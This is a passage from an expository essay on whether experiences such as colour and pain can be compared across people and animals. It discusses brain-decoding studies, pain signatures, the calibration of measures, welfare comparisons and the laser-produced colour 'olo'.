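The classifier did significantly better than chance because the brain's colour preferences vary across the visual field in much the same way in different people. In some areas, for example, the parts that handle the centre of gaze responded more to yellow, while those that handle the edges responded more to red or green. The researchers could also predict a voxel's preferred colour in V1, V2, V4 and a nearby area called LO1. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) quotes Bartels as surprised that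 even subtle differences between colours produced such similar activity across brains.

Matching the brains without using colour was important because, with thousands of voxels and only three colours, a flexible enough translation can turn Ann's three patterns into any three patterns in Ben's brain, including his patterns for the same colours in the wrong order. If the researchers had fitted the translation to the colours, they would have built in the correspondence they wanted to test.

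The result shows that different brains respond to the same colours in partly the same way. It does not show that the colours look the same to different people, because the classifier learns only to match activity patterns to what was on the screen. Suppose a red ring produces the same activity in Ben's visual cortex as in Ann's, but some later difference between their brains gives him the experience she has when she looks at green. The classifier would still correctly label his activity "red". In the earlier formula, experience = F(n, b), the experiment compares the recorded activity n but does not measure b, which is everything else that might matter.

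If the swap happened earlier, so that Ben's eyes sent his cortex the signals for green when he looked at red, and the rest of his visual system were like Ann's, the classifier would label his red rings "green". Its success is therefore some evidence that such early swaps are not common. If later studies found similar responses at further stages, there would be fewer stages where a difference could go undetected. But a researcher would still need the assumption of uniformity to conclude that Ann and Ben see alike. Bannert told Dolan that people's experiences could differ drastically even though their neural activity is similar.

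The patterns the classifier relies on may also have little to do with how colours look. Yellow does not seem more central to Ann than red, even if it produces more activity in the part of her cortex that handles the centre of her gaze. The density of different cones varies across the retina, which could produce such biases in everyone without contributing to anyone's experience of yellow. The experiment was also small, and Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* points out that all the participants had normal colour vision and that the scanner averaged activity over millimetres of tissue.

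Three colours provide only three pairwise distances, so they reveal little about whether two people's colour spaces have the same shape. Experiments with photographs can compare many more distances. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* used label-free alignment on the patterns that natural scenes produced in different brains. The method matched the same visual area well from one person to another, and from one mouse to another. In general, later visual areas aligned well with each other but not with early ones. But this method too would succeed even if the corresponding patterns went with different experiences.

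### Similarity in the brain and in the stimulus

If brain activity explains the apparent similarity between colours better than the coloured objects do, that might count against externalism. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz calls this the internal-dependence argument and directs it at representationalists such as Dretske and Tye, who hold that experiencing a colour consists in tracking a property of surfaces, usually the way they reflect light.

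1. If that theory is right, the likeness between two colour experiences comes from a likeness between the properties they track.
2. Blue looks more like purple than like green.
3. The way blue surfaces reflect light is, if anything, more like the way green surfaces do than the way purple ones do.
4. In V4, the activity for blue is more like the activity for purple.
5. So the likeness between the experiences comes from the brain, not from the surfaces.

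A simplified example shows how the third step can be true. Suppose a blue surface reflects 60% of short-wavelength light, 30% of medium and 10% of long. A green surface reflects 30%, 60% and 10%, and a purple one 60%, 10% and 60%. The straight-line distance is about 42 from blue to green and about 54 from blue to purple, because purple surfaces also reflect a lot of long-wavelength light.

In *The Real Trouble for Phenomenal Externalists*, Pautz uses evidence about pain, taste and smell, which he thinks is much better than intuitions about brains in vats or swapped colours. In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* (2014), he argues that both sides have overlooked this evidence.

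An externalist can reject the first step of Pautz's argument, that whatever an experience consists in must also account for how similar it is to other experiences. *In Defense of the Armchair* makes a similar reply on behalf of naive realists, who think that the objects people see are part of the experience. It argues that scientific findings count against naive realism only together with philosophical premises that naive realists already reject. But an externalist who rejects Pautz's premise needs another explanation of why blue looks more like purple.

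Another reply is that blue and purple surfaces do have something in common, since both affect the visual system in a way that makes them look bluish. But they share this only because of how human brains respond to them, so the explanation still depends largely on the brain.

The externalist can also point out that, on almost any theory, brain activity would predict judgements of similarity better than surfaces do. V4 lies between the tomato and Ann's answer, and nearer causes usually predict an effect better than distant ones. Better prediction is therefore weak evidence about what experience consists in. The mismatch in the third step is a more serious problem for the externalist.

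Externalism does better with shape. Pautz holds that nobody could have Ann's experience of the tomato without seeming to see something round. This is easy to explain if her visual system represents roundness by responding to round things. It is harder to explain if the experience is just a pattern of firing that is not itself round and might occur in a brain that had never interacted with a round object. Pautz considers this the best argument for externalism. He answers it by proposing that brain states give people the ability to represent shapes in a way that no further physical relation explains. Many philosophers would be reluctant to accept this.

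### Noise, anatomy and unused structure

Each voxel in Brouwer and Heeger's scans was a 3-millimetre cube containing a great many neurons. Suppose half of the neurons in a voxel fire at 10 spikes per second for red and 2 for green, and the other half do the opposite. The average is 6 for both colours. If every voxel is mixed in this way, the distance between the responses to red and green is zero in the scan but large among the neurons. Brouwer and Heeger therefore warn that an area where decoding fails may still contain many colour-selective neurons.

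Noise has the opposite effect and makes identical responses look different. If Ann sees the same red twice, and each of 100 voxels has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared distance between the two recordings is

2 × 100 × 1² = 200,

which corresponds to a distance of about 14. Researchers can correct for this by recording each colour in two separate runs. If a₁ and a₂ are the patterns for red in the two runs, and b₁ and b₂ are those for green, they calculate

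(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂),

which means multiplying the two differences voxel by voxel and adding up the results. Noise in one run is unrelated to noise in the other, so on average it cancels out and leaves the true squared distance.

Even with this correction, noise limits how well two people can appear to match. If Ann's table of distances correlates at 0.6 with a second table from her brain, and Ben's at 0.5 with a second from his, we would expect Ann's and Ben's tables to correlate at only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55, even if their underlying structures were identical. Some people's recordings are much clearer than others'. In Brouwer and Heeger's experiment, decoding accuracy from V4 ranged from 21% in one person to 64% in another. A researcher who ignored these differences could mistake a poor recording of Ben's brain for an unusual colour space.

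Noise can also create a false match within one brain. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, tables from different areas of the same person's brain were especially similar, perhaps because the areas shared noise. Comparing one person's V1 with another person's V4 avoids this problem, since noise in the two brains is unrelated. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* also looked for structure that eight people's brains shared when viewing the same photographs. But averaging across people or selecting what they share removes the individual differences that a comparison of Ann with Ben is meant to find.

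Anatomical differences between people make it hard to know which parts of two brains to compare. *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* (Ribeiro, York and colleagues, 2023) found enough variation in the maps in areas V2 and V3 to challenge the standard account of how those areas are organised. RSA doesn't require matching individual voxels, but the researcher still has to decide where Ben's V4 begins and ends. If she includes part of a neighbouring area by mistake, his distances may differ from Ann's for that reason alone.

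A better scanner would reduce these problems, but it would not show which distances in Ann's brain make a difference to her. Suppose a later cell receives signals from the two groups of neurons in the earlier example. The table shows the cell's response if it adds the two groups' firing rates, and its response if it doubles the first rate and subtracts the second.

| What the later cell does | (10, 20) | (20, 10) | (20, 40) |
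|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the rates | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Doubles the first rate and subtracts the second | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A cell that adds the rates responds the same way to the first two patterns, and the other cell responds the same way to the first and the last. All three patterns are distinct in the recording, but if the rest of Ann's brain received only one cell's output, two of the patterns would have the same effect on everything she did. This is why Paßler and Doerig require later processing to use the relations among the patterns. A recording of the two groups alone can't show which cell is there. The researcher would also have to record the later stages, or change the activity and see whether Ann's judgements change.

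## Comparing how strong an experience is: pain in people and animals

Doctors usually measure how strong a pain is by asking patients to rate it, often from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that pain researchers rely mainly on such scales, even though they are inaccurate and hard to compare.

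### The same rating for different pains

Suppose that pain came in a common unit, so that we could write down how much each pain hurts. Ann and Ben each rate a pain as a share of the worst pain they can feel:

rating = 10 × pain ÷ worst pain.

| Heat on the forearm | Ann's pain | Ben's pain | Rating each gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 47 °C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 49 °C | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Worst pain they can feel | 10 | 20 | 10 |

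At any given temperature, Ben's pain is twice as strong as Ann's. They put the three temperatures in the same order, and both find 47 °C three times as painful as 45 °C. Doubling every pain leaves the order and ratios unchanged, so no question about Ben's own pains would reveal that he suffers twice as much as Ann.

People who feel the same pain can also rate it differently. If Ben felt exactly what Ann feels but reserved 10 for an imagined injury twice as painful as anything he could feel, he would rate 49 °C at 3.5.

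People can also compare pain with other sensations, for instance by adjusting a sound until it seems as strong as the pain. If Ben's pains were twice as strong as Ann's but his other experiences were the same as hers, he would choose louder sounds than she does. But if all his experiences were twice as strong, he would choose the same sounds. A structuralist might say there is no real difference between them in that case, because their experiences are related in the same ways, while an intrinsicalist could say that Ben feels more. Uneven spacing between experiences can help show which of Ben's colours corresponds to Ann's red, but it can't establish a common unit for their pain, because doubling every experience preserves the unevenness.

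### How a brain signature of pain works

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues tried to measure pain from brain activity. In four studies with 114 people, they built and tested a "signature", a pattern of activity across many brain areas that predicts how much pain a person will report.

The signature came from scans of 20 people. During scanning, each person received four temperatures 12 times each, for 10 seconds at a time. The temperatures were chosen individually to match that person's ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale, where 1 was warm but not painful. They averaged 41.0, 43.3, 45.4 and 47.1 °C. A computer then looked for the weighted combination of voxels, within brain areas that earlier research had linked to pain, that best predicted the ratings.

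To apply the signature to a new scan, a researcher multiplies the activity a_i in each voxel by its weight w_i and adds up the results:

response = Σ w_i × a_i.

If there were only three voxels, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, a scan with activity of (1, 1, 1) would give a response of 0.6, and one with activity of (3, 2, 1) would give 1.9. Wager and colleagues classified a response above 1.4 as painful, so only the second scan would count as pain.

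The researchers trained the method on 19 participants, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for everyone, so each prediction was for a person whose data had not been used in training. The predictions were off by about one point on average. The other three studies tested the finished signature on new people. In the table, sensitivity is the share of painful scans (or the more painful ones, in the drug test) that the signature classified correctly, and specificity is the share of the other scans it classified correctly.

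| Comparison | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct choice between two scans of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and harmless warmth | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and a photograph of an ex-partner after a painful breakup | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Painful heat before and during an opioid painkiller | 21 | 86% | 62% | 76% |

In the study with 33 people, the signature still predicted pain ratings after the researchers accounted for temperature, so it wasn't just measuring heat.

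The last column is the most reliable because it compares two scans of Ann's own brain, so she doesn't have to use the rating scale as anyone else does. For the same reason, it can't show whether her pain is stronger than Ben's. The computer couldn't learn this from the original 20 people either. If Ann rated 46 °C a 7 and Ben rated 49 °C a 7, the training would treat the two pains as equal, and nothing in the training data would show it if Ann's hurt twice as much.

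### Why one person reports more pain than another

By giving everyone the same heat, researchers can test whether brain activity explains why some people report more pain. Robert Coghill and colleagues did this with 17 volunteers, heating a patch of skin on each person's leg to about 49 °C, according to Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Brain Imaging Confirms that People Feel Pain Differently* (2003). The least sensitive person rated the pain at around 1 out of 10, and the most sensitive at almost 9.

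People who reported more pain had more activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps locate a painful stimulus and gauge its strength, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in how unpleasant the pain feels. Activity in the thalamus, which passes signals from the spinal cord to the cortex, hardly differed. Coghill suggested that similar signals reach most people's brains, and that past experience, mood and expectations then make the pain stronger or weaker. He also concluded that doctors should base treatment on what patients report.

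A later team that included Coghill could not find the link again. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, tested 101 adolescents and adults with heat at 48 °C. Their pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. The heat strongly activated the usual brain areas, but the amount of activity did not track differences in the ratings. Wager's signature responded to the heat in all 101 people, but the strength of its response had a correlation of only 0.002 with their ratings. A model the team trained on its own data did no better than chance. Painful cold gave the same negative result in 73 people.

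The scanner was sensitive enough to detect smaller effects. It detected a difference in the same person's brain activity between 47 and 48 °C, and people who rated a sound as stronger had more activity in the auditory cortex.

Hoeppli and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the conflict with the 2003 study. The earlier team had used a different scanner and applied the heat for 30 seconds instead of 10. It had also compared only the six most sensitive people with the six least sensitive, so the link it found might have been due to chance. Hoeppli and colleagues still found no link when they restricted their analysis to adults, or to a group resembling the 2003 volunteers. They added that if a small change in procedure could remove the link, it would be a poor basis for a medical test.

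They did not think people were merely using the scale differently. One reason was that people who gave low ratings needed a larger rise above 43 °C before their ratings reliably increased, which suggests that they felt less. But using the scale differently could have the same effect. Suppose everyone's ratings vary by about half a point from trial to trial. If a one-degree rise adds 1 point to Ann's rating but only 0.5 to Ben's, because he halves all his numbers, the rise will be harder to detect in his ratings even if they feel the same pain.

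### Pain markers in 2025 and 2026

In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) blamed the conflicting results on small samples. They combined six sets of brain scans from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. In the main analysis, 399 people received laser pulses of the same energy, and their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9. People who reported more pain had stronger responses in many brain areas, including the ones Coghill had identified. For half of the voxels where responses were linked to pain ratings, researchers would need at least 280 people to have a good chance of detecting the link.

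Even 101 people might not be enough to detect a real correlation between a voxel's activity and people's ratings. If the true correlation were 0.3, the measured correlation would lie between about −0.21 and 0.68 in 95% of experiments with 17 people, and between about 0.11 and 0.47 in 95% of experiments with 101 people. A single voxel needed a correlation of about 0.30 to pass Hoeppli and colleagues' threshold, so they would have missed this correlation about half the time.

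Sample size is a weaker explanation for the result with Wager's signature, because that result came from one test rather than thousands. The experiment included 101 people and measured a correlation of 0.002, so the true correlation there is unlikely to be above 0.2. In the 2025 study, the signature predicted differences between people in some sets of scans but not in others.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a new model on 199 people to predict who would report more pain. In 200 others, it explained about 24% of the variation in ratings. The 399 people came from two datasets, and people in one gave much higher ratings. Judging by the reported difference, dataset membership alone would explain about 22% of the variation, so a model could have done nearly as well just by identifying each person's dataset. But the new model also explained 15% and 23% of the variation when tested on each dataset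 separately, so its predictions also reflected differences in pain.

Even 24% does not help much with one patient. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and removing 24% of the variance leaves

1.7 × √(1 − 0.24) ≈ 1.5 points.

A doctor using the model would predict Ben's rating only slightly better than one who guessed the average for everyone. Adding questionnaires and other behavioural tests raised the share of variation explained to about 36%.

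The difference between tracking pain in one person and comparing it between two people is clearer in electrical recordings from the scalp. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) gave 161 people brief laser pulses in two sessions about four weeks apart, then tested whether the patterns they found held in a separate group of 111.

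| Ratings to explain | Variation explained at first | Same people, other session | Separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people's average ratings | 14–17% | Over 11% | About 0% |
| One person's ratings from pulse to pulse | About 8% | Over 8% | About 13% |

Recordings also explained about a quarter of the change in a person's average rating between the two sessions. Tiemann and colleagues concluded that such recordings are better for tracking one person's pain than for comparing pain between people.

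The separate group was an imperfect test of comparisons between people. It differed in age and received fewer pulses, and the experimenters had adjusted the strength of the laser for each person. If they gave sensitive people weaker pulses, they removed some of the difference that the pattern was supposed to explain. The pattern's failure therefore shows that it does not transfer easily to a new experiment, but brain activity could still be related to differences in pain between people.

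Some differences between people may be easier to measure than how strong their pain is. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed scalp recordings from 633 people and found that variability in brain activity tracked how well a person could tell different pain intensities apart. But Ann and Ben, in the first example, could be equally good at this even if his pains were twice as strong as hers.

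### Using reports to build a measure that corrects reports

Researchers do not yet agree on which brain response an objective measure of pain should use. An article from the International Association for the Study of Pain explains the appeal of a pain scanner by comparing it to a thermometer, which means a doctor does not have to ask a patient to rate a fever from 0 to 10.

The comparison can also be circular, because researchers train a pain signature to predict reports. Suppose Ben rates a pain at 3 and the signature, trained on other people, predicts 6. He may be understating his pain, or the same brain activity may go with less pain in him than in them. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the signature, because it captures only how activity relates to ratings in other people. To trust it over Ben, they have to assume uniformity, meaning that brain states correspond to experiences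 in him the same way they do in others.

The choice of training data also matters. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing pain signatures failed to predict people's facial expressions of pain. The researchers had to train a new signature on the expressions themselves, and it overlapped little or not at all with the existing ones. If Ben winces but gives a low pain rating, a signature trained on facial expressions may therefore indicate more pain than one trained on ratings.

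A signature can still be more accurate than the individual reports behind it. If each rating has a random error of 1 point, the average of 100 ratings has an error of 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1 points. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, so if everyone in the training group understated severe pain, the signature would understate it too.

Philosophers of science call this kind of difficulty the problem of coordination. Michel defines it in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* as the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what it is meant to measure. Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they seemed to need a thermometer they already trusted.

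Scientists studying temperature made progress by comparing imperfect methods. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and compared the temperature he calculated with the thermometer's reading. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, while mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. People had begun with their sense of warm and cold, but they eventually trusted thermometers enough to correct it. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

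Pain researchers could do the same. They would start from reports, find brain and body measures that usually agree with them, and then use those measures to question the occasional report that does not fit. Suppose Ben rates a pulse at 6 on Monday and an identical pulse at 3 on Tuesday. If his brain response, his facial expression and the amount he would pay to avoid another pulse are unchanged, he has probably changed how he uses the scale. If his brain response and facial expression are weaker and he would pay less, the second pulse probably hurt less.

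In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel defends calibration against sceptics who say nobody can check the accuracy of methods for detecting consciousness. Pauen argues that flaws in introspective reports do not limit how accurate an outside measure can become, because the natural sciences have overcome similar problems. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) proposes looking for the best explanation of regularities in the data and using each result to improve the next round of measurement.

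This is a good reply to the charge that a measure built from reports can never correct a report. It works less well for comparing strength between people. Two thermometers in the same water should give the same reading, but we don't know whether the same heat causes Ann and Ben the same pain. If every experience is twice as strong for Ben as for Ann, his reports, facial expressions and choices can still all agree with one another and with hers.

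### Comparing utility between persons

Economists had a similar dispute about utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person got more satisfaction than another. He retold a story about a Brahmin who said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked the claim but saw no scientific way to refute it. He thought treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical choice.

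The mathematics of utility has the same gap as the pain scale. If an economist works out Ann's utility u from her choices between gambles, then

v = a × u + b

describes those choices equally well for any b and any positive a. The numbers a and b change the unit and the zero point, so her choices do not reveal either of them.

John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people can compare satisfaction by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. He thought that if two people behave alike in similar circumstances, we should not assume without evidence that they differ in some hidden way. So we have reason to doubt that Ben's pains are all twice as strong as Ann's, since nothing about him suggests it. This principle helps less when people behave differently, as Coghill's and Hoeppli's volunteers did.

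Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, objects to comparing experiences by imagining being someone else. A person who does this may discover only her own preferences. To imagine the other person's experiences correctly, she would also need to know already how strong they are. Browning thinks the method is doubtful for people and probably impossible for animals.

### What similar anatomy allows

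Browning writes about animal welfare, which she understands as how good or bad an animal's experiences feel. She compares measurements of two animals' welfare to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit with no formula for converting between them. In her example, two otters she worked with, Paddy and Sneezy, each receive a crayfish. Paddy then scores 200 and Sneezy 100 on a combined measure of signs such as vocalisation and heart rate. Across all conditions, from worst to best, Paddy's scores range from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180.

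One way to compare them is to assume that both otters have the same capacity for good and bad experiences. Each otter's lowest score then counts as 0 and its highest as 1, which gives

Paddy: (200 − 15) ÷ (350 − 15) ≈ 0.55

Sneezy: (100 − 2) ÷ (180 − 2) ≈ 0.55.

They enjoy the crayfish equally. But if we assume instead that a given score means the same amount of pleasure in both otters, Paddy enjoys hers twice as much. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on which assumption we have reason to accept.

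Browning thinks shared anatomy and evolutionary history can support either assumption. The brain structures that produce good and bad feelings seem to have a common origin at least across mammals, which is some reason to expect similar capacities. To compare scores directly, a researcher also needs evidence that the animals express feelings in similar ways. Heart rate may be a better guide than behaviour, since prey animals often stay quiet when they are in pain. The same behaviour can also differ in meaning between species: urinating in a new place is scent-marking in mice but a sign of fear in rats. Agreement between several independent signs would strengthen the case.

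Similar anatomy is only rough evidence of similar pain, even within one species. People have much the same brain structures, yet they rate the pain of the same heat anywhere from almost 0 to 10. If those ratings reflect real differences in pain, people with the same structures can feel different amounts of pain from the same injury. The worst pains people can feel may still be similar.

The problem is greater for a zoo manager who has to choose between a heated rock for one lion and new logs for ten lungfish. Browning thinks neither assumption is likely to hold for such different animals. An octopus differs even more, and if its pain has a different physical basis from ours, we cannot rely on similar anatomy at all to compare them.

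### Counting neurons

Some writers on animal ethics have proposed comparing species by their number of neurons. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the proposal as part of a project on moral weight, meaning how much an animal's interests should count in a decision. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million. If the capacity for pain grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human's worst pain is roughly 390 times as strong as a chicken's.

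The ratio depends heavily on the assumption of proportional growth, and neuron counts alone do not justify it.

| Capacity for pain grows with | Human capacity ÷ chicken capacity |
|---|---|
| The number of neurons | 390 |
| The square root of the number | 20 |
| The logarithm of the number | 1.3 |

Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, acknowledges some advantages. Researchers can in principle count neurons in any species, and the counts correlate to some extent with mental abilities that may matter morally. Using them is also better than ignoring animals altogether. But Rethink Priorities gives several reasons to doubt that they measure how strong an experience is:

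- Neuron counts do not measure how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the connections between neurons, the distances between them, and how fast they send signals and recover.
- Intelligence may not make pain worse. A person can take comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end, which a less intelligent animal may not be able to do.
- Some studies have linked greater pain to larger volume in relevant brain areas, while others have linked it to smaller volume.
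- Bees can do things that scientists once thought required a large brain, such as recognising by sight an object they have only touched.

Brain scans do not support the proposal either. More activity in some areas can accompany more pain, but according to Rethink Priorities, the pattern of activity and its effects matter more than the number of active neurons. For instance, Wager's signature gives some voxels negative weights, so more activity in them lowers the predicted pain.

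A defender of neuron counts could reply that they measure an animal's capacity for pain rather than the pain it feels at one moment. This would explain why people with similar brains report such different pains. But the defender still needs evidence that capacity grows with the number of neurons at the same rate in every species, and Browning points out that this is itself an assumption about similarity. More neurons might also increase the total amount of an animal's experience, by letting it see more detail or remember more, without making its pains stronger.

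Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts only as one of several measures. Višak (2022) argues instead that species with different mental abilities have the same capacity for welfare. If so, the zero–one calculation for the two otters would also work for a human and a chicken, provided researchers could find the best and worst states of each.

Browning suggests that when neither similarity assumption has enough support, people may have to make a moral decision without comparing how strong the experiences are. For example, a zoo manager could treat the best possible lives for a lungfish and a lion as equally important, even if the lion can feel three times as much.

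## Altered senses, brain stimulation and joined brains

An active brain region may be producing an experience or only responding to it, as Discover Magazine's *Where Does Conscious Experience Come From?* points out. To find out which, researchers can change one thing in the brain or its input, keep everything else as steady as they can, and check whether the experience changes as predicted.

Suppose areas A and B both become active when Ann sees red. If a researcher silences B and Ann still sees red, the activity in B was probably a consequence of her experience. If silencing A makes the red disappear, her experience depends on A. But it also depends on her retina, where few people think the experience occurs. The researcher would learn more by stimulating A while Ann's eyes are shut. If she then sees red, A can produce the experience without the eye, though perhaps only by activating other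 areas.

### A colour that no ordinary light produces

The eye is the easiest place to intervene. The retina has three types of cone cell, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. Their sensitivities overlap, so any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) avoided this by aiming a laser at individual cones.

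They first mapped a patch of each participant's retina and classified its 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light while delivering about 100,000 pulses of visible laser light per second. By choosing which cones received the pulses, they could produce several colours with a single wavelength. Aiming only at M cones produced a colour they named "olo", after the ratio 0 : 1 : 0 for L, M and S. Participants saw it as a square about twice as wide as the full moon, a little to one side of where they were looking.

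In the control condition, the pulses landed two cones away from their targets. The wavelength was the same, but the square took on the laser's ordinary colour. The colour therefore depended on which cones received the light, as the researchers had predicted.

Five people made 222 colour matches. Three were co-authors of the paper, who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing. The other two came from one of the laboratories and did not know the purpose. Olo and an adjustable colour alternated in the same square, a second at a time, and the participant turned dials until the two looked the same. Even the purest blue-green light, with a wavelength between 501 and 512 nanometres, looked paler than olo, so all the participants had to add white to olo to match it.

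A made-up example shows why adding white is informative. Suppose the purest blue-green light excites L, M and S cones by 40, 60 and 20 units, and no ordinary light gives M cones more than half of the total. If Ann has to add 10 units of white for each cone type to olo, then

olo = (40, 60, 20) − (10, 10, 10) = (30, 50, 10).

The M cones' share is 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%, which is more than any ordinary light can give them.

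The light still fell well short of stimulating M cones alone. Fong and colleagues estimated that the target cones captured only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and neighbouring cones captured the rest. In three of the participants, about 30% of the cones were M cones. If the stray light spread evenly among the cones, their M cones received about 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.30, or 53%, of the captured light.

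Besides the colour matches, the evidence includes a test in which participants could tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, although the line and background were equally bright. When the pulses missed their targets, the participants could only guess.

### Whether olo is new

Participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and always gave it the top saturation rating of 4, while the purest ordinary lights of a similar hue averaged 2.9. Mollon (2025), in *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour*, therefore considers olo an unusually saturated teal rather than a new hue. He also thinks people may have seen it before. Cells in the retina compare the signals from different cones, and staring at the complementary colour before looking at blue-green light may drive those cells beyond their normal range too. Mollon says only an experiment could show whether this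 method can match olo. Fong and colleagues reply that the effects of such methods fade too quickly to measure precisely.

The vision researcher John Barbur also says that olo is not a new colour, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists say they've discovered a new color*. Ball accepts the description "novel colour" in *Is there a colour never seen before*, but adds that the brain interprets the signal as a kind of green.

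This disagreement is mostly about what counts as a new colour. Ordinary light cannot produce olo, but people can place it on the familiar hue circle, beyond the most vivid teal.

The participants chose similar wavelengths in their colour matches, but each compared two of their own experiences, olo and the teal they normally see. If Ben's colour experiences were the reverse of Ann's, he could still make the same match.

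Experiments on single cones show that a cone's type is not enough to predict what colour a person will see. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019) found in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* that a cone's type helped predict what colour people saw when light hit it, but the colour varied considerably even between cones of the same type. In *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming*, two people named the colour of tiny flashes. One called the long-wavelength flashes red 47.7% of the time and the other 32.5%, and both saw many of the flashes as colourless. If the same type of cone can produce different colours in one eye, researchers have even less reason to assume that it produces the same colour in everyone.

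### Gene therapy for colour vision

Gene therapy can give cones a new pigment. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues treated adult male squirrel monkeys that had a form of red–green colour blindness because they were born without the L pigment. The researchers used a virus, injected behind the retina, to deliver the human gene for the pigment, and some of the M cones began to make it. The monkeys had learned to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones for a reward. Before treatment they could not find blue-green or reddish-violet patches, but about 20 weeks after treatment they began to find them, and the improvement lasted.

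The experiment showed that an adult brain can use a signal it did not have during development. It did not show what the monkeys saw, as Fong and colleagues note. To see why, suppose that a grey patch excites S, M and L cones by 50 units each, and a blue-green patch excites them by 50, 50 and 40. Before treatment, the monkey's brain compares only S with M:

| Patch | S − M | S − L (after treatment only) |
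|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 0 |
| Blue-green | 0 | 10 |
| Reddish violet (50, 50, 60) | 0 | −10 |

The new signal separates all three patches, so the monkey would pass the test however they look to it. It might see hues it had never seen before. But if its brain treats S − L as more of the old blue–yellow signal, the blue-green patch might look grey with bluish specks, and the violet patch grey with yellowish specks.

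Asking the monkey which patches look alike might not settle the matter. A mixture of plain, bluish and yellowish specks can vary in two ways, just as ordinary hues do, so the similarity structure might be much the same. A structuralist could then conclude that the experiences are the same too, but an intrinsicalist would not. The experiment bears on changes within one animal, so to compare its new experience with a human's, we would also have to assume uniformity across the two species.

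A person who had the treatment could say whether anything looked new. But *Dyschromatopsia*, a review from January 2024, reported that there was still no effective treatment for red–green colour blindness in people. The human trials have treated achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones do not work from birth and most people see no colour at all. Fischer, Michalakis and colleagues (2020) described one such trial in *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors*.

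*A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* compared brain scans of four children, aged 10 to 15, before and after treatment. After treatment, signals from cones reached the visual cortex in two of them and formed a map of the visual field, which was not seen in nine untreated patients. This is good evidence that the treatment worked in those two children, but a map in the cortex does not show that they saw colours.

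In 2023 Ayelet McKyton and colleagues asked four treated patients what had changed. The patients did not describe a dramatic difference, and standard colour tests found no colour vision. But they said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before, and more specialised tests showed that they could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye. This is one of the better comparisons within a person, because doctors had treated one eye in each patient, so patients could compare their two eyes on the same day instead of relying on memory. The patients had gained some sensitivity to colour, but what they described was unlike the colours most people see.

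Fong and colleagues suggest using their laser to send a colour-blind man's brain the signals it would receive if some of his cones contained the missing pigment. He could describe the result at once. If he saw an unfamiliar colour, he would know that it differed from his other colours, but not whether it was the red that Ann sees.

### Stimulating the cortex

Researchers can also bypass the senses by stimulating the brain directly. In 1874 Robert Bartholow applied current to the brain of a conscious patient, which caused her pain and probably hastened her death, according to Scientific American. From the 1930s to the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield used a safer version of this technique to map the cortex of patients who were awake during surgery. Surgeons still do this to avoid removing tissue that a patient needs for movement, speech or sensation.

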